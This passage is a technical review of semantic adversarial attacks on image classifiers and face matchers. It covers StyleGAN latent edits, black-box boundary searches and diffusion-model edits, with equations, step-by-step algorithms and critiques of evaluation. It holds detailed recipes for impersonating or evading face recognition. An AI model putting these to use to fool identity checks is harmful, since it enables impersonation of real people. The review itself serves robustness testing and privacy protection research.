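The StarGAN attack on face matchers could adjust 401,408 weights, enough to build an adversarial pattern with little relation to the named attribute. Inverting a photograph into StyleGAN's W+ space gives a latent code of only 9,216 numbers. The edits the search can find depend on which of these numbers may change and by how much.

### Four ways to change a code

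The most restricted search moves the code w along a direction d that corresponds to a known attribute:

w′ = w + αd

To find d for glasses, researchers can generate thousands of faces, sort them with a glasses classifier and fit a flat boundary between the codes of faces with glasses and those without. The direction perpendicular to this boundary is d. The attacker then adjusts only α, which sets how far the face moves towards wearing glasses.

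Changing one channel of style space S is about as restrictive, since many channels control a single visible attribute.

A less constrained attack adjusts every number for one or more layers. These numbers aren't labeled by attribute, so someone has to look at the edited image to see which attributes changed.

The attacker can also mix in the code w₂ of another image, for all layers or only some of them:

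w′ = (1 − t)w + t·w₂

*FaceAnonyMixer* (2025), a method for anonymising portraits, mixes the latent code of a real face with that of a random synthetic one. The simplest version also changes attributes that should stay the same, because StyleGAN doesn't fully separate a person's identity from the rest of the picture.

### What the layers control

A generator of 1024 × 1024 images has two layers at each of nine resolutions, starting at 4 × 4. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, attacked the 18 layers in three groups of six:

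| Layers | Resolution | In a generator of bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6, coarse | 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 | Camera viewpoint |
| 7–12, middle | 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 | Choice of furniture |
| 13–18, fine | 256 × 256 to 1024 × 1024 | Colours and details of materials |

For faces, pose and head shape depend mostly on the coarse layers, facial features and hair on the middle layers, and colour and skin texture on the fine layers. A tester can keep face shape fixed by freezing the coarse layers, but this also fixes the pose, so the search will miss any failure caused by a turned head. The search may still change several attributes at once, because the fine layers affect skin tone, lipstick and the tint of the light.

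### Adjusting whole layers

Poursaeed and colleagues' attack changes the style values y, the noise maps η, or both. It repeats these two updates:

y ← y − ε · sign(∇_y J(F(g(y, η)), ℓ))

η ← η − δ · sign(∇_η J(F(g(y, η)), ℓ))

Here g is the generator, F is the attacked classifier, and ℓ is the label to which F assigns the lowest probability for the starting image. The loss J is small when F outputs ℓ. J has no term for similarity to the source, so the image stays close only because the steps are small and the search stops at the first error.

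The attack can start from an inverted photograph, but most of the experiments used images that StyleGAN had generated from random numbers.

The twelve test categories, all from the LSUN dataset, were cars, cats and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms. Changing the styles caused an error after 6.8 steps on average, or 9.1 when the error had to be a particular wrong label. At a step size of 0.004, each style value moves by at most about 0.03 in 6.8 steps. But many values move at once, and their effects add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on pixels.

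The attack reduced accuracy from 88.9% to 0% on LSUN, and from 95.7% to 0% for a gender classifier on celebrity portraits. Three paid workers then labelled each of 4,800 adversarial LSUN images. The majority label matched the original for 98.7% of the images with altered styles and 99.7% of those with altered noise, so the classifier was wrong about nearly all of them.

Poursaeed and colleagues did not run the label study on the portraits, although it mattered more there. They note that some edits made women's faces more masculine and removed men's beards. People may also have labeled the edited portraits differently from the originals, so the valid success rate on this task could be far below 100%.

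An 18-layer generator's noise maps contain about 2.8 million values per image, nearly as many as the 3.1 million pixel values in its output. Changing the noise fooled the LSUN classifiers in only 3.7 steps on average, and the effects were hard to see. Such an attack is closer to a pixel attack than to an attribute edit, so a test of named attributes should keep the noise maps fixed.

The accuracy of a classifier with a certified defence against small pixel changes also fell, from 63.1% to 21.7% on images with altered styles and to 37.8% on images with altered noise.

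### Choosing and weighting facial attributes

Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, started from known attribute directions but allowed the attack to bend them. The aim was to make a face matcher accept a photograph of one person as a chosen second person. The edited image is

x* = G(w + Σᵢ (dᵢ + nᵢ)),

where dᵢ is the direction for attribute i. A small network computes the correction nᵢ from the difference between the matcher's internal features for the two people. The five attributes are smiling, glasses, moustache, pale skin and "blurry", which describes the photograph rather than the person.

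The search minimises

L = ω · L_stealth + (1 − ω) · L_match.

L_match falls as the edited face becomes more similar to the target in the matcher's vector space. L_stealth is small when each dᵢ + nᵢ is short and points in nearly the same direction as dᵢ. L_stealth discourages other edits but does not prevent them, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may leave the range of the named attributes. Even when the cosine between dᵢ + nᵢ and dᵢ is 0.9, the sideways movement can be nearly half as large as the movement along the attribute.

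At each step, the attack calculates how much changing each attribute would improve the match and updates only the one that would improve it most. It also resets ω to make the weighted sum of the two losses' gradients as short as possible. For example, if the stealth gradient is (1, 0) and the matching gradient is (0, 2), weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the shortest sum, (0.8, 0.4). A small step in the opposite direction then lowers both losses at the same rate. If the shortest sum is zero, no small step can lower both losses, and the attack has reached a compromise between them.

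Jia and colleagues paired 100 source faces with ten targets in each of two portrait collections. They built each image against two matchers and tested it on a third, to which the attack sent no queries. The matchers accepted one in 100 pairs of strangers. The success rates on the first collection, FFHQ, were as follows:

| Attack | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues' feature mixing | 8.5% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
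| *Adv-Attribute* without attribute selection | 44.1% | 49.1% | 30.7% |
| *Adv-Attribute* without adaptive weights | 45.5% | 49.1% | 31.3% |
| Full *Adv-Attribute* | 46.3% | 49.9% | 31.9% |

Choosing the attributes added 0.8 to 2.2 points, and adapting the weights added less than one point. Most of the lead over feature mixing must come from something else, perhaps the StyleGAN editor or the freedom to adjust the editing directions. The 1,000 pairs share only ten targets, so a single target that the matchers easily confuse with other people can affect 100 results.

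The attack succeeded more often, on 56.6% to 61.6% of FFHQ pairs, against a matcher trained to resist pixel attacks. But the simplest pixel attack also succeeded more often against this matcher, about 20% of the time compared with at most 3.7% against the ordinary matchers. Training against pixel attacks shouldn't make them more effective, so this matcher may have accepted more pairs of strangers at the threshold used. The acceptance rate for unedited pairs would show whether it did.

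*Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* later tested *Adv-Attribute* on other photographs. In each test, it reports a success rate of about 84% to 86% on one matcher, presumably the one used to build the images, and 23% to 32% on the others. The set-up may explain why these transfer rates are mostly lower than the original ones.

Jia and colleagues measured similarity to the source images with mean squared error, which compares pixels, and FID, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of images. Lower is better for both. On FFHQ, mean squared error was 69.6, against 96.0 for feature mixing, and FID was 74.9, against 138.2. Neither measure tests identity, and a set of realistic portraits of the wrong people could score well on FID. Jia and colleagues state that attribute edits in StyleGAN do not change identity, but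 Roich and colleagues had already measured a loss of identity similarity when such edits turned the head. Without a user study, it is unknown how many of the successful images still looked like the source person.

### How far a code can move before the person changes

*StyleAT* puts a hard limit on the edit. Its attack, BoundStyle, adds a change δ to the photograph's StyleGAN3 code l and minimises

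sim(F(G(l + δ)), F(x_e)), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β.

F is the matcher's feature extractor and x_e is a second photograph of the same person, so the attack tries to make the matcher reject a true match. It takes 30 gradient steps and shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds the budget β. The averages below cover seven matchers and 372 pairs of photographs from LFW and VGG-Face. The matchers again accepted about one in 100 pairs showing different people.

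| Edit budget β | Still recognised, LFW | Still recognised, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| 1.5 | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 45.8% | 37.1% |

People also became substantially worse at recognising the edited faces at β = 3, so some of the matchers' rejections at that budget were probably correct. The results at smaller budgets are better evidence that the matchers made errors. Part of the fall at β = 1 may come from reconstructing the photographs rather than editing them. Testing the matchers on unedited reconstructions would show whether it does.

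BoundStyle's errors seem to come from visible changes. Filters that remove fine noise, such as JPEG compression, restored at most 6 points of accuracy against BoundStyle, but up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate, an attack based on a diffusion model. The main directions BoundStyle found were ageing, pose and lighting. It found them without labels, so a tester who wants to hold apparent age fixed would have to block that direction or discard images where age changed.

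### Searching with only the model's answers

BoundStyle needs the matcher's gradients. In *Latent-HSJA*, the attack described by Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, the attacker sees only the label that the model outputs. The objective is

minimise ‖w_adv − w_src‖₂, subject to F(G(w_adv)) = y_target.

The attack looks for the code closest to the source whose image still receives the chosen wrong label. It adapts HopSkipJump, an earlier pixel attack, and works as follows:

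1. Invert the source image, and also an image that the model already gives the target label.
2. Start at the second code and move straight towards the source code. Halve the interval repeatedly to find the point where the answer changes, which lies on the model's decision boundary.
3. From that point, take many small random steps. Count a step as +1 if the image still gets the target label and −1 if it doesn't. The average of the steps, with these signs, points away from the boundary into the target region.
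4. Move in that direction, taking a shorter step if the answer is no longer the target label. Then return to step 2 from the new point.

A made-up example of one round in two dimensions shows why this brings the code closer. Suppose the source code is (0, 0) and the model outputs the target label for any code (p, q) where p + 2q is greater than 3, a rule the attacker doesn't know. The attacker starts at (4, 0), searches along the line to the source, and finds the boundary at (3, 0), a distance of 3 from the source.

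The attacker now tries tiny steps in four directions:

| Direction | Change in p + 2q | Target label? | Signed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | Yes | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | +2 | Yes | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | +2.2 | Yes | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 | No | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The signed directions add up to (0.8, 2.4), which points the same way as (1, 3). The true perpendicular to the boundary is (1, 2), so four yes-or-no answers gave a fair estimate of it. A step of length 3 along the estimated direction leads to about (3.95, 2.85). The line from there to the source crosses the boundary at about (1.23, 0.89), which is 1.51 from the source. The closest point on the boundary is 1.34 away, so a second round can improve the result only slightly.

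A code in W+ has 9,216 dimensions, so a few random steps estimate the true direction poorly. When queries are scarce, the estimate's alignment with the true direction is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of queries to dimensions. For the same number of queries, an estimate in W+ is therefore about 4.6 times better aligned than one over the 196,608 pixel values of a 256 × 256 image.

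Na and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that recognises 307 celebrities, using 100 images whose label stayed the same after inversion. They compared it with the original HopSkipJump, which changes pixels. Higher identity similarity and lower perceptual distance both mean a closer match.

| Queries | Identity similarity, latent search | Identity similarity, pixel search | Perceptual distance, latent search | Perceptual distance, pixel search |
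|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.665 | 0.538 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| 5,000 | 0.797 | 0.728 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 20,000 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

The latent search does better with few queries because even its early images are clean faces, while the pixel search's early images still contain visible noise. The latent search hardly improves after 5,000 queries. The pixel search can keep shrinking its changes until they are invisible, but any edit to the latent code that changes the target model's output may have to be visible.

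The comparison also favours the latent search, whose scores measure the edited image against the reconstruction of the source rather than the photograph, and so omit the reconstruction error. The pixel search has no reconstruction error because it starts from the photograph.

The attack success rate is 100% by construction, because the search starts from an image with the target label and accepts only images that keep it. Even the unedited starting image, a picture of the target person, would count as a success. As the code moves towards the source, the face must at some point stop looking like the target person and start looking like the source person. If the model's label changes at the same point as people's judgement, the final image is an ambiguous blend and the model has made no error. A tester can't tell from the similarity scores which side of that point an image is on, so they have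 to ask people whom they see. Na and colleagues found some results unsatisfactory even when the two codes were very close.

With the company's permission, they also attacked a commercial celebrity-recognition service from Clarifai, which covered more than 10,000 people and returned one name with a probability. Over five pairs of celebrities, with about 20,000 queries per pair, the average identity similarity was 0.694. At the price they quote, $0.001 per query, one image cost about $20.

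An attacker may not need a photograph of the target person to begin. Na and colleagues ran randomly generated faces through the 307-person classifier. Among 1,000 faces, it identified 183 to 242 of the 307 people, depending on the generator's training data. Among 80,000, it identified at least 305.

### Hiding from face recognition

People can use the same search on their own photographs, so that a company that scrapes social media cannot identify them. Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar (2023), in *CLIP2Protect*, look for a protected image x_p that minimises

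D(x_p, x_t) − D(x_p, x),

where D is the distance between a matcher's vectors, x is the original photograph and x_t shows a chosen other person. The first term makes the matcher confuse the user with that person (impersonation). The second stops it from linking the protected image to the user's other photographs (dodging). Shamshad and colleagues point out that users mainly need dodging, although most earlier methods aimed at impersonation. A matcher that accepts the protected image as a stranger may still accept it as the user.

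The method inverts the photograph with the e4e encoder, then tunes the generator as in pivotal tuning. In one example, the commercial service Face++ scored the match between the reconstruction and the original at 62.38 before tuning and 98.96 after.

The search then changes the latent code so that the face appears to wear make-up the user has described in words. People accept that a friend may look different with make-up, which gives the attack some room to change the picture. One constraint keeps the code close to its starting point, and another preserves attributes that carry identity. Because the user doesn't know which matcher a company will run, the method relies on the attack transferring to matchers it wasn't built against. Shamshad and colleagues report a success rate 12.06 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier protection method when a matcher compares two faces.

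A privacy edit should prevent face matchers from identifying a person whom friends can still recognise. A stronger edit fools more matchers but makes the person harder for friends to recognise. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) reports that changing a face's semantic code towards a target also visibly shifts its shape and structure towards the target's. It therefore uses a diffusion model and adds a constraint to preserve the original face's structure.

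Other recent methods also use diffusion models. *MASQUE* (2025) limits its changes to local make-up and needs no target person. *Flux-Guard* (2026) alters the image only late in generation and adjusts the strength of the attack according to how visible the change is. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) edits the facial expression instead of adding make-up. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a newer threat, in which someone asks a chatbot that can read images to infer a person's age or location from a photograph. Its method also lets the user recover the original picture.

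*SIDeR* (2026) has the opposite aim. It changes how a face looks to people while keeping it recognisable to machines. Someone could use this to log in with a photograph without showing other people what they look like.

A matcher's operator can weaken all of these protections by training on similar edits. *StyleAT* did this with a fast, three-step version of BoundStyle. Before this training, one matcher recognised 38.0% of people in LFW images with DiffPrivate's strongest edits. Afterwards it recognised 88.9% in the same images, although the training had not included DiffPrivate. The edits were made without knowledge of the new defence, as is usually true of protected photographs posted years ago. The operator can retrain the matcher at any time, including after others have saved copies that the user can't change.

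White-box attacks on the retrained matchers still worked fairly often. With BoundStyle at β = 2, one matcher recognised 84.3% of LFW faces after retraining, up from 70.8%. A user with access to the new matcher could regain some protection, but scraping companies rarely give that access.

### Where StyleGAN still works

StyleGAN remains useful for editing many portraits quickly. BoundStyle took 8.3 seconds per image on one graphics card, while DiffPrivate took 79.1 seconds. When both were limited to six seconds, a matcher was 98.6% accurate on DiffPrivate's edits and 50.9% accurate on BoundStyle's at its largest budget. Preparing StyleAT's 52,269 training pairs, which involved inverting the photographs and adjusting the generator, took about nine days of computing on a single card, though later training runs could reuse the results.

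The portraits must resemble the generator's training data, in which every face is cropped and aligned to a standard position. Shamshad and colleagues warn that inversion errors can be large for extreme poses and viewpoints, which are common on social media. StyleAT's data preparation discarded pairs when the software couldn't find a face or its landmarks, so its results may not hold for faces in a crowd or seen from the side.

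A StyleGAN trained on faces also can't edit a photograph of a street. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) criticises Latent-HSJA for this dependence on a single category, its reconstruction errors and its small search space. Poursaeed and colleagues could test cars and cats because StyleGANs for those categories already existed. An attacker needs an editor trained on a much wider range of images to handle most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or a photograph with several kinds of object.

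## Changing attributes inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model trained on ImageNet covers all 1,000 classes but has no compact code like StyleGAN's w. It turns noise into a picture over dozens of steps, so the effect of a change depends on where and at which step the attacker makes it.

### Where and when to intervene

The earliest thing an attacker can change is the starting noise, which determines the whole picture if the sampler adds no fresh noise later. An attacker can also add a small change to the noisy image after each step. Other attacks act inside the denoising network, usually a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy image to a small grid of features and then expands it back to full size. The attacker can shift the features in the smallest grid, or retrain the network's weights slightly so that the same noise produces a different picture.

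At noise level t, the image is a mixture of the picture x₀ and noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Early in denoising, α_t might be 0.01, which leaves the picture with a tenth of its normal contrast. Noise hides everything but the broadest shapes, so the network can determine only features such as layout and pose. By the time α_t reaches 0.99, these are fixed and the network is filling in details such as strands of hair. A change made this late has few steps left to affect anything else and tends to end up as local texture. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes early steps, which affect structure, from late ones, which refine detail.

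Earlier attacks worked mostly in the late denoising steps. AdvDiffuser (2023) adds a small gradient step to each intermediate image, and AdvDiff (2024) also updates the starting noise. Both need gradients from the attacked classifier, which was trained on clean photographs and gives poor gradients on images that are mostly noise. Dai and colleagues argue that this is why the two attacks leave visible local patterns and hardly alter the content.

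SemDiff, an attack by Dai and colleagues, gives the classifier the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture rather than the noisy image. Even early in denoising, this estimate shows the main content without the noise. When they fed the classifier the noisy image instead, the attack's success rate on a gender classifier fell from 100% to 65.7%.

Their tests with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, support the claim about texture. On ImageNet pictures made to fool a ResNet-50 classifier, compression cut the success rates of the late-step attacks by about half, from 99.1% to 50.1% for AdvDiff and from 97.9% to 52.4% for AdvDiffuser. The success rates of the attacks that alter content fell by about 30%, from 98.8% to 71.3% for SemDiff and from 94.7% to 65.8% for Song and colleagues' GAN attack.

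### Learning a shift for each attribute

SemDiff adds a shift Δh_t to the U-Net's deepest features. Its sampling equation is

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t(ε_θ(x_t | Δh_t)) + D_t(ε_θ(x_t)) + σ_t z_t.

Here ε_θ is the network's noise estimate, and P_t is the guess at the clean picture after subtracting that estimate. D_t adds back slightly less noise than was subtracted, and σ_t z_t is fresh random noise, which is zero for most of the process. The shift affects only P_t, because if it also affected D_t, the two changes would nearly cancel. For example, if α_t is 0.50, α_{t−1} is 0.52, and the shift changes the noise estimate by δ, shifting both would change the first term by −0.721δ and the second by +0.693δ, cancelling 96% of the effect.

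For each attribute, a small network F computes the shift from the current features and the step number. To train it, Dai and colleagues invert 1,000 images, denoise each one with and without the shift, and compare the two guesses at every step. The comparison uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors in the same space. For a smile, the two captions are "face" and "smiling face", and the loss is

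L_direction = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖),

where ΔT is the difference between the vectors of the two captions and ΔI is the difference between the vectors of the edited and unedited images. The loss is zero when the image changes in the same direction as the caption. Simply moving the image towards "smiling face" could replace the face with a more typical smiling one, whereas the directional loss asks only for the change. Another term penalises differences between the edited and unedited guesses.

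The last part of the training loss is adversarial and is small when the attacked classifier f gives the edited guess the attacker's target label. F therefore learns a shift that CLIP recognises as a smile and that also moves f's prediction towards "male".

### Combining the shifts

With the shifts learned, the attack looks for a weight w for every attribute i at every editing step t, by minimising

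L_CE(f(P_t), y_target) + λ₁ · L_CE(g(P_t), y_source) + λ₂ · Σ|w_it|.

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when a classifier gives high probability to the stated label. The first term rewards fooling f, the second rewards pictures that another classifier, g, still puts in the original class, and the third keeps the weights small. For faces and animals, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 10.

One attack runs as follows:

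1. Draw random starting noise and random weights.
2. In the early steps, add the weighted sum of the shifts to the features, and adjust the weights by gradient descent at each step.
3. Once the guess at the clean picture is close enough to the final picture, stop editing and denoise normally.
4. In the last steps, add fresh noise to improve the picture's quality.
5. If f gives the finished picture the target label, stop. Otherwise run the process again with the updated weights, up to 40 times.

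Weights can be negative. In one published example of a woman classified as male, the weights largest in magnitude are −0.2754 on smiling and +0.1284 on a strong jawline.

The second classifier, g, a VGG16 network, is meant to preserve the class appearance, but step 5 checks only f, so the attack can return a picture that g also misclassifies. Raising λ₁ made the successful attacks use larger weights and produced less realistic pictures, as measured by FID, which compares image statistics (lower is better). The objectives for the two classifiers evidently conflict, as one would expect if the classifiers rely on some of the same features.

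Dai and colleagues made 1,000 pictures for each attack and compared SemDiff with AdvDiff using the same starting noise:

| Task | Attacked model | Success, SemDiff | Success, AdvDiff | FID, SemDiff | FID, AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women classified as male, CelebA-HQ | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 27.6 | 28.8 |
| | ViT | 100% | 100% | 19.8 | 22.7 |
| Dogs classified as cats, AFHQ | ResNet-50 | 95.4% | 96.9% | 26.4 | 30.5 |
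| | ViT | 94.6% | 93.7% | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| Churches, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 98.9% | 28.6 | 31.7 |
| | ViT | 98.2% | 97.6% | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Any class, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 98.5% | 99.1% | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| | ViT | 97.4% | 98.3% | 28.1 | 35.3 |

CelebA-HQ contains celebrity portraits, and AFHQ contains animal faces. ViT is a vision transformer, a different type of network from ResNet-50. The two attacks succeed about equally often, but SemDiff has better image quality, with a lower FID in seven of the eight rows. The success rates shown are attack success rates, not valid success rates.

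All the attacked pictures were generated from random noise rather than from photographs. Dai and colleagues use "sampled image" to mean the picture that the same noise would have produced without any shift. This image has no reconstruction error, but a tester should still run the attacked model on it before editing. The method could presumably start from an inverted photograph, since training F already uses inverted images, but this would introduce reconstruction errors, and the success rates in the table might not hold.

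### How much of the success belongs to the attribute

Dai and colleagues also trained ordinary shifts, without the adversarial loss, and attacked the gender classifier with both kinds. When they edited a single attribute, they raised its weight until the classifier erred. The weights below are average absolute values over successful attacks.

| Attribute changed | Success, ordinary shift | Weight | Success, adversarial shift | Weight |
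|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 90.6% | 1.293 | 100% | 0.433 |
| Eyebrows | 69.3% | 1.442 | 99.9% | 0.729 |
| Jawline | 45.6% | 1.270 | 99.2% | 0.503 |
| Five attributes together | 76.6% | 0.414 | 100% | 0.174 |

The success of ordinary shifts depends heavily on the attribute, but adversarial shifts succeed almost every time with every attribute, as they did when Qiu and colleagues mixed StarGAN's features. The adversarial loss about doubled the success rate of the "jawline" shift against the same classifier, so it must have added something to the shift that fools this classifier. The CLIP loss doesn't penalize the addition because it only compares overall directions. JPEG compression undid more than a quarter of SemDiff's successes on ImageNet, so part of the addition may be fine texture. Compression may also undo successes because the search stops at the first error, which leaves many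 pictures so close to the classifier's decision boundary that any disturbance can restore the right answer.

The ordinary shifts are therefore better for testing whether a classifier handles different smiles or jawlines. The adversarial shifts show how easily an attacker who knows the classifier can fool it with a natural-looking picture.

Five ordinary shifts together did worse (76.6%) than smiling alone, even though the five included smiling and the attack could have set the other four weights to zero. The joint search has to satisfy g and keep the weights small within only 40 rounds, whereas the single-attribute search could keep raising one weight. The weaker result probably reflects these limits rather than a safer combination of attributes.

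Dai and colleagues conclude that several slight changes can replace one large one. But 0.174 is the average weight across five attributes, so the total is 0.87, about twice the 0.433 required when changing only the smile. The same weight may also be more visible for one attribute than for another. Changing all five attributes gave a slightly better FID than changing the smile alone (27.6 versus 28.9).

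### Fine-tuning the noise or the network

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, start from real photographs and name no attributes. Their first method, Semantic Transformation, turns a photograph x into noise and then adjusts the noise, the network's weights or both. It minimises

λ · LPIPS(x, x̂) − KL(f(x), f(x̂)),

where x̂ is the regenerated picture and LPIPS is the perceptual distance between the two images. KL measures how far the classifier's probabilities have moved, so the search tries to make it large. To save memory, the search uses only 15 denoising steps, and the finished picture uses 40.

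The noise for a 256 × 256 picture contains 196,608 numbers, as many as the picture, and the network has far more weights than that. The search therefore has at least as much freedom as a pixel attack. Only the perceptual term in the loss keeps the edited image close to the source, and it penalises changes to the nose the same way as changes to the hair.

Their second method, Latent Masking, needs a second photograph from another class. It computes a map of the regions that most influence the classifier, then replaces those regions of the source's noise with noise from the other photograph:

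x̂_T = (1 − m) · x_T(source) + m · x_T(other)

The mask m is 1 where the attack transplants noise and 0 elsewhere. The attack enlarges the mask until the classifier misclassifies the image. The paper describes the threshold δ as the percentage of the map to keep, and lowers it from 100. If that were literally true, the attack would start with a complete copy of the other photograph, so δ is presumably a percentile below which the map is set to zero. Computing the map requires gradients, but not through the diffusion model, which makes this method faster.

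Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 500 portraits. The attacked model had to recognise the same 307 celebrities as in the Latent-HSJA tests, and an attack succeeded if the model gave any wrong name. In the substitute setting, the attack took its gradients from an ImageNet classifier and got only answers from the attacked model.

| Method | Success | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
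| Two sets of unedited portraits | – | 30.7 | – |
| Joshi and colleagues' attack, AttGAN, age only | 71.8% | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Latent-HSJA, 1,000 queries | 100% | 83.5 | 45.9 |
| Transformation of the noise, white-box | 100% | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| Transformation of the network, white-box | 99.2% | 36.6 | 30.8 |
| Transformation of the noise, substitute | 59.2% | 115.0 | 206.1 |
| Transformation of the network, substitute | 100% | 96.9 | 66.6 |
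| Latent Masking, six versions | 98.8–99.8% | 64.4–67.1 | 18.9–27.5 |

The first row gives a floor for FID with this number of images, and the white-box transformations come close to it. Their changes were mostly small and confined to one area, even though the attack acted on the starting noise. Intervening early can change a picture's content, but a small intervention with a perceptual penalty doesn't have to. The substitute gave the search poor information about which parts of a face matter for identity, and the search altered details across a much larger area.

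Latent Masking is risky in a test of identity because the edited face may no longer show the same person. Wang and colleagues observe that the features tied to identity usually lie around the nose, eyes, chin and forehead, which are the areas the mask transplants. The diffusion model also alters areas outside the mask, which they list as a limitation.

Both forms of white-box transformation did much worse on gender classification than on identity recognition, with success rates of 76% to 78% and FID scores between 98 and 116. Using the substitute and adjusting both parts raised success to 97.4% but also raised FID to 235. A plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that a slight change can move a face from one of 307 identities to a similar one, while a gender classifier has only one boundary and most faces lie far from it.

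Latent-HSJA had an FID of 28.6 on the gender task, slightly better than the unedited portraits. Its search starts from a picture of another person. After only 1,000 queries, its images may still look like that person, and FID would not measure this resemblance.

### Searching with only the model's answer

The attack of Wang and Cullina, in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, which they call AdvDiffEdit, needs no gradients or scores. It builds on SDEdit, a simple editing method that adds noise to a picture part of the way and then removes it. The strength t runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much noise goes in. At low strength the picture comes back nearly unchanged, and at high strength the diffusion model redraws much of it. Different noise gives different versions, and the attack looks for one that the classifier gets wrong:

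1. Encode the photograph and add random noise at strength 0.3.
2. Let the network guess the clean picture in a single step, and ask the classifier for its label. Try up to 50 samples of noise, and keep the first whose guess gets a wrong label.
3. Make small random changes to that noise. Keep a change if the label stays wrong and the guess moves closer to the photograph.
4. Denoise fully and check the label again. If it is still wrong, stop.
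5. If the full denoising restored the right label, repeat from the new picture at a lower strength. If step 2 found nothing, repeat at a higher strength.

The one-step guess saves time because a full denoising run takes many calls to the network. But it can mislead, since the remaining steps may remove whatever caused the error. Wang and Cullina argue that the guess is closer to the finished picture at low strength, but that errors are easier to find at high strength. They therefore search coarsely first and then reduce the strength. They prove that an error survives if the guess lies far enough beyond the decision boundary, assuming that the gap between the guess and the finished picture shrinks as the strength falls.

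On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, AdvDiffEdit used about 1,000 queries and 24.1 seconds per image, and fooled a ResNet-50 on 96.8% of them. HopSkipJump, the pixel attack that Latent-HSJA adapts, used 5,000 queries and 42.6 seconds per image, and fooled it on 92.0%. AdvDiffEdit's redrawn pictures were more realistic than HopSkipJump's noisy ones, with an FID of 68.2 against 115.0, but they differed more from the originals, with a perceptual distance of 0.144 against 0.043.

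Success depended on how much the attack could redraw:

| Highest strength allowed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without step 3 | 5.6% | 35.5% | 75.4% | 97.3% |
| Success with step 3 | 5.4% | 30.7% | 72.4% | 93.7% |

Wang and Cullina treat the need for higher strengths as a sign that the attack makes semantic changes instead of adding noise. But the attack would also need higher strengths if it worked by changing the image's true label, because a model that redraws more of a bird is more likely to draw another species. When a text prompt guides the denoising, the attack adds to this risk by weakening the guidance whenever the classifier is about to return to the correct label, which lets the picture drift further. If the prompt names the object, weaker guidance does less to keep the picture in the correct class.

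### Changing content without naming it

AdvDiffEdit doesn't control which attributes change. Two well-known attacks from 2023 use gradients from a substitute classifier but don't specify attributes either. Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) inverts the photograph and then optimises the starting noise. Computing the gradient through 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so ACA takes the gradient at the finished picture, multiplies it by a constant and applies it directly to the noise. This shortcut, called the skip gradient, treats the denoising steps as if they only scaled the noise. DiffAttack (not the 2026 face recognition attack of the same name) adds a term to its loss to keep the diffusion model's attention consistent. Attention is the mechanism that relates parts of the picture to one another, so this helps preserve the layout.

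Jiang and colleagues, several of whom developed ACA, report that even a small change to the inverted noise can make the picture lose its likeness to the source. Their method, APA, therefore first trains a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA, to reproduce the one photograph under attack, so that the model tends to return to it even from disturbed noise. APA adjusts the network to preserve the source, much as pivotal tuning does for StyleGAN, whereas Wang and colleagues adjusted it to cause the error.

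APA's second stage optimises either the starting noise or the numbers that represent the prompt. Jiang and colleagues made the images against a ResNet-50 and tested them on nine other classifiers:

| Attack | What it optimises | Transfer | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | Starting noise, skip gradient | 59.5% | 0.37 |
| APA | Starting noise, skip gradient | 75.3% | 0.25 |
| APA | Starting noise, full gradient | 88.0% | 0.23 |
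| APA | Prompt numbers, full gradient | 62.1% | 0.09 |

These rates include photographs that the classifiers already got wrong. The average error was 6.8% on the unedited photographs and 7.6% on reconstructions after the LoRA training, so reconstruction explains very little of APA's success. Optimising the prompt numbers kept pictures much closer to the source but lowered the transfer rate by 26 points. When Jiang and colleagues merged the two stages into one loss, putting more weight on similarity made the pictures more faithful and the attack less effective.

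AdvDiffEdit's images, made against a ResNet-50, fooled three other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average, while HopSkipJump's fooled them 7.1% of the time. Jiang and colleagues found that the same three types of classifier misclassify 3.5% to 12.1% of unedited photographs in a similar test set, so HopSkipJump's changes had almost no effect on models they weren't made for.

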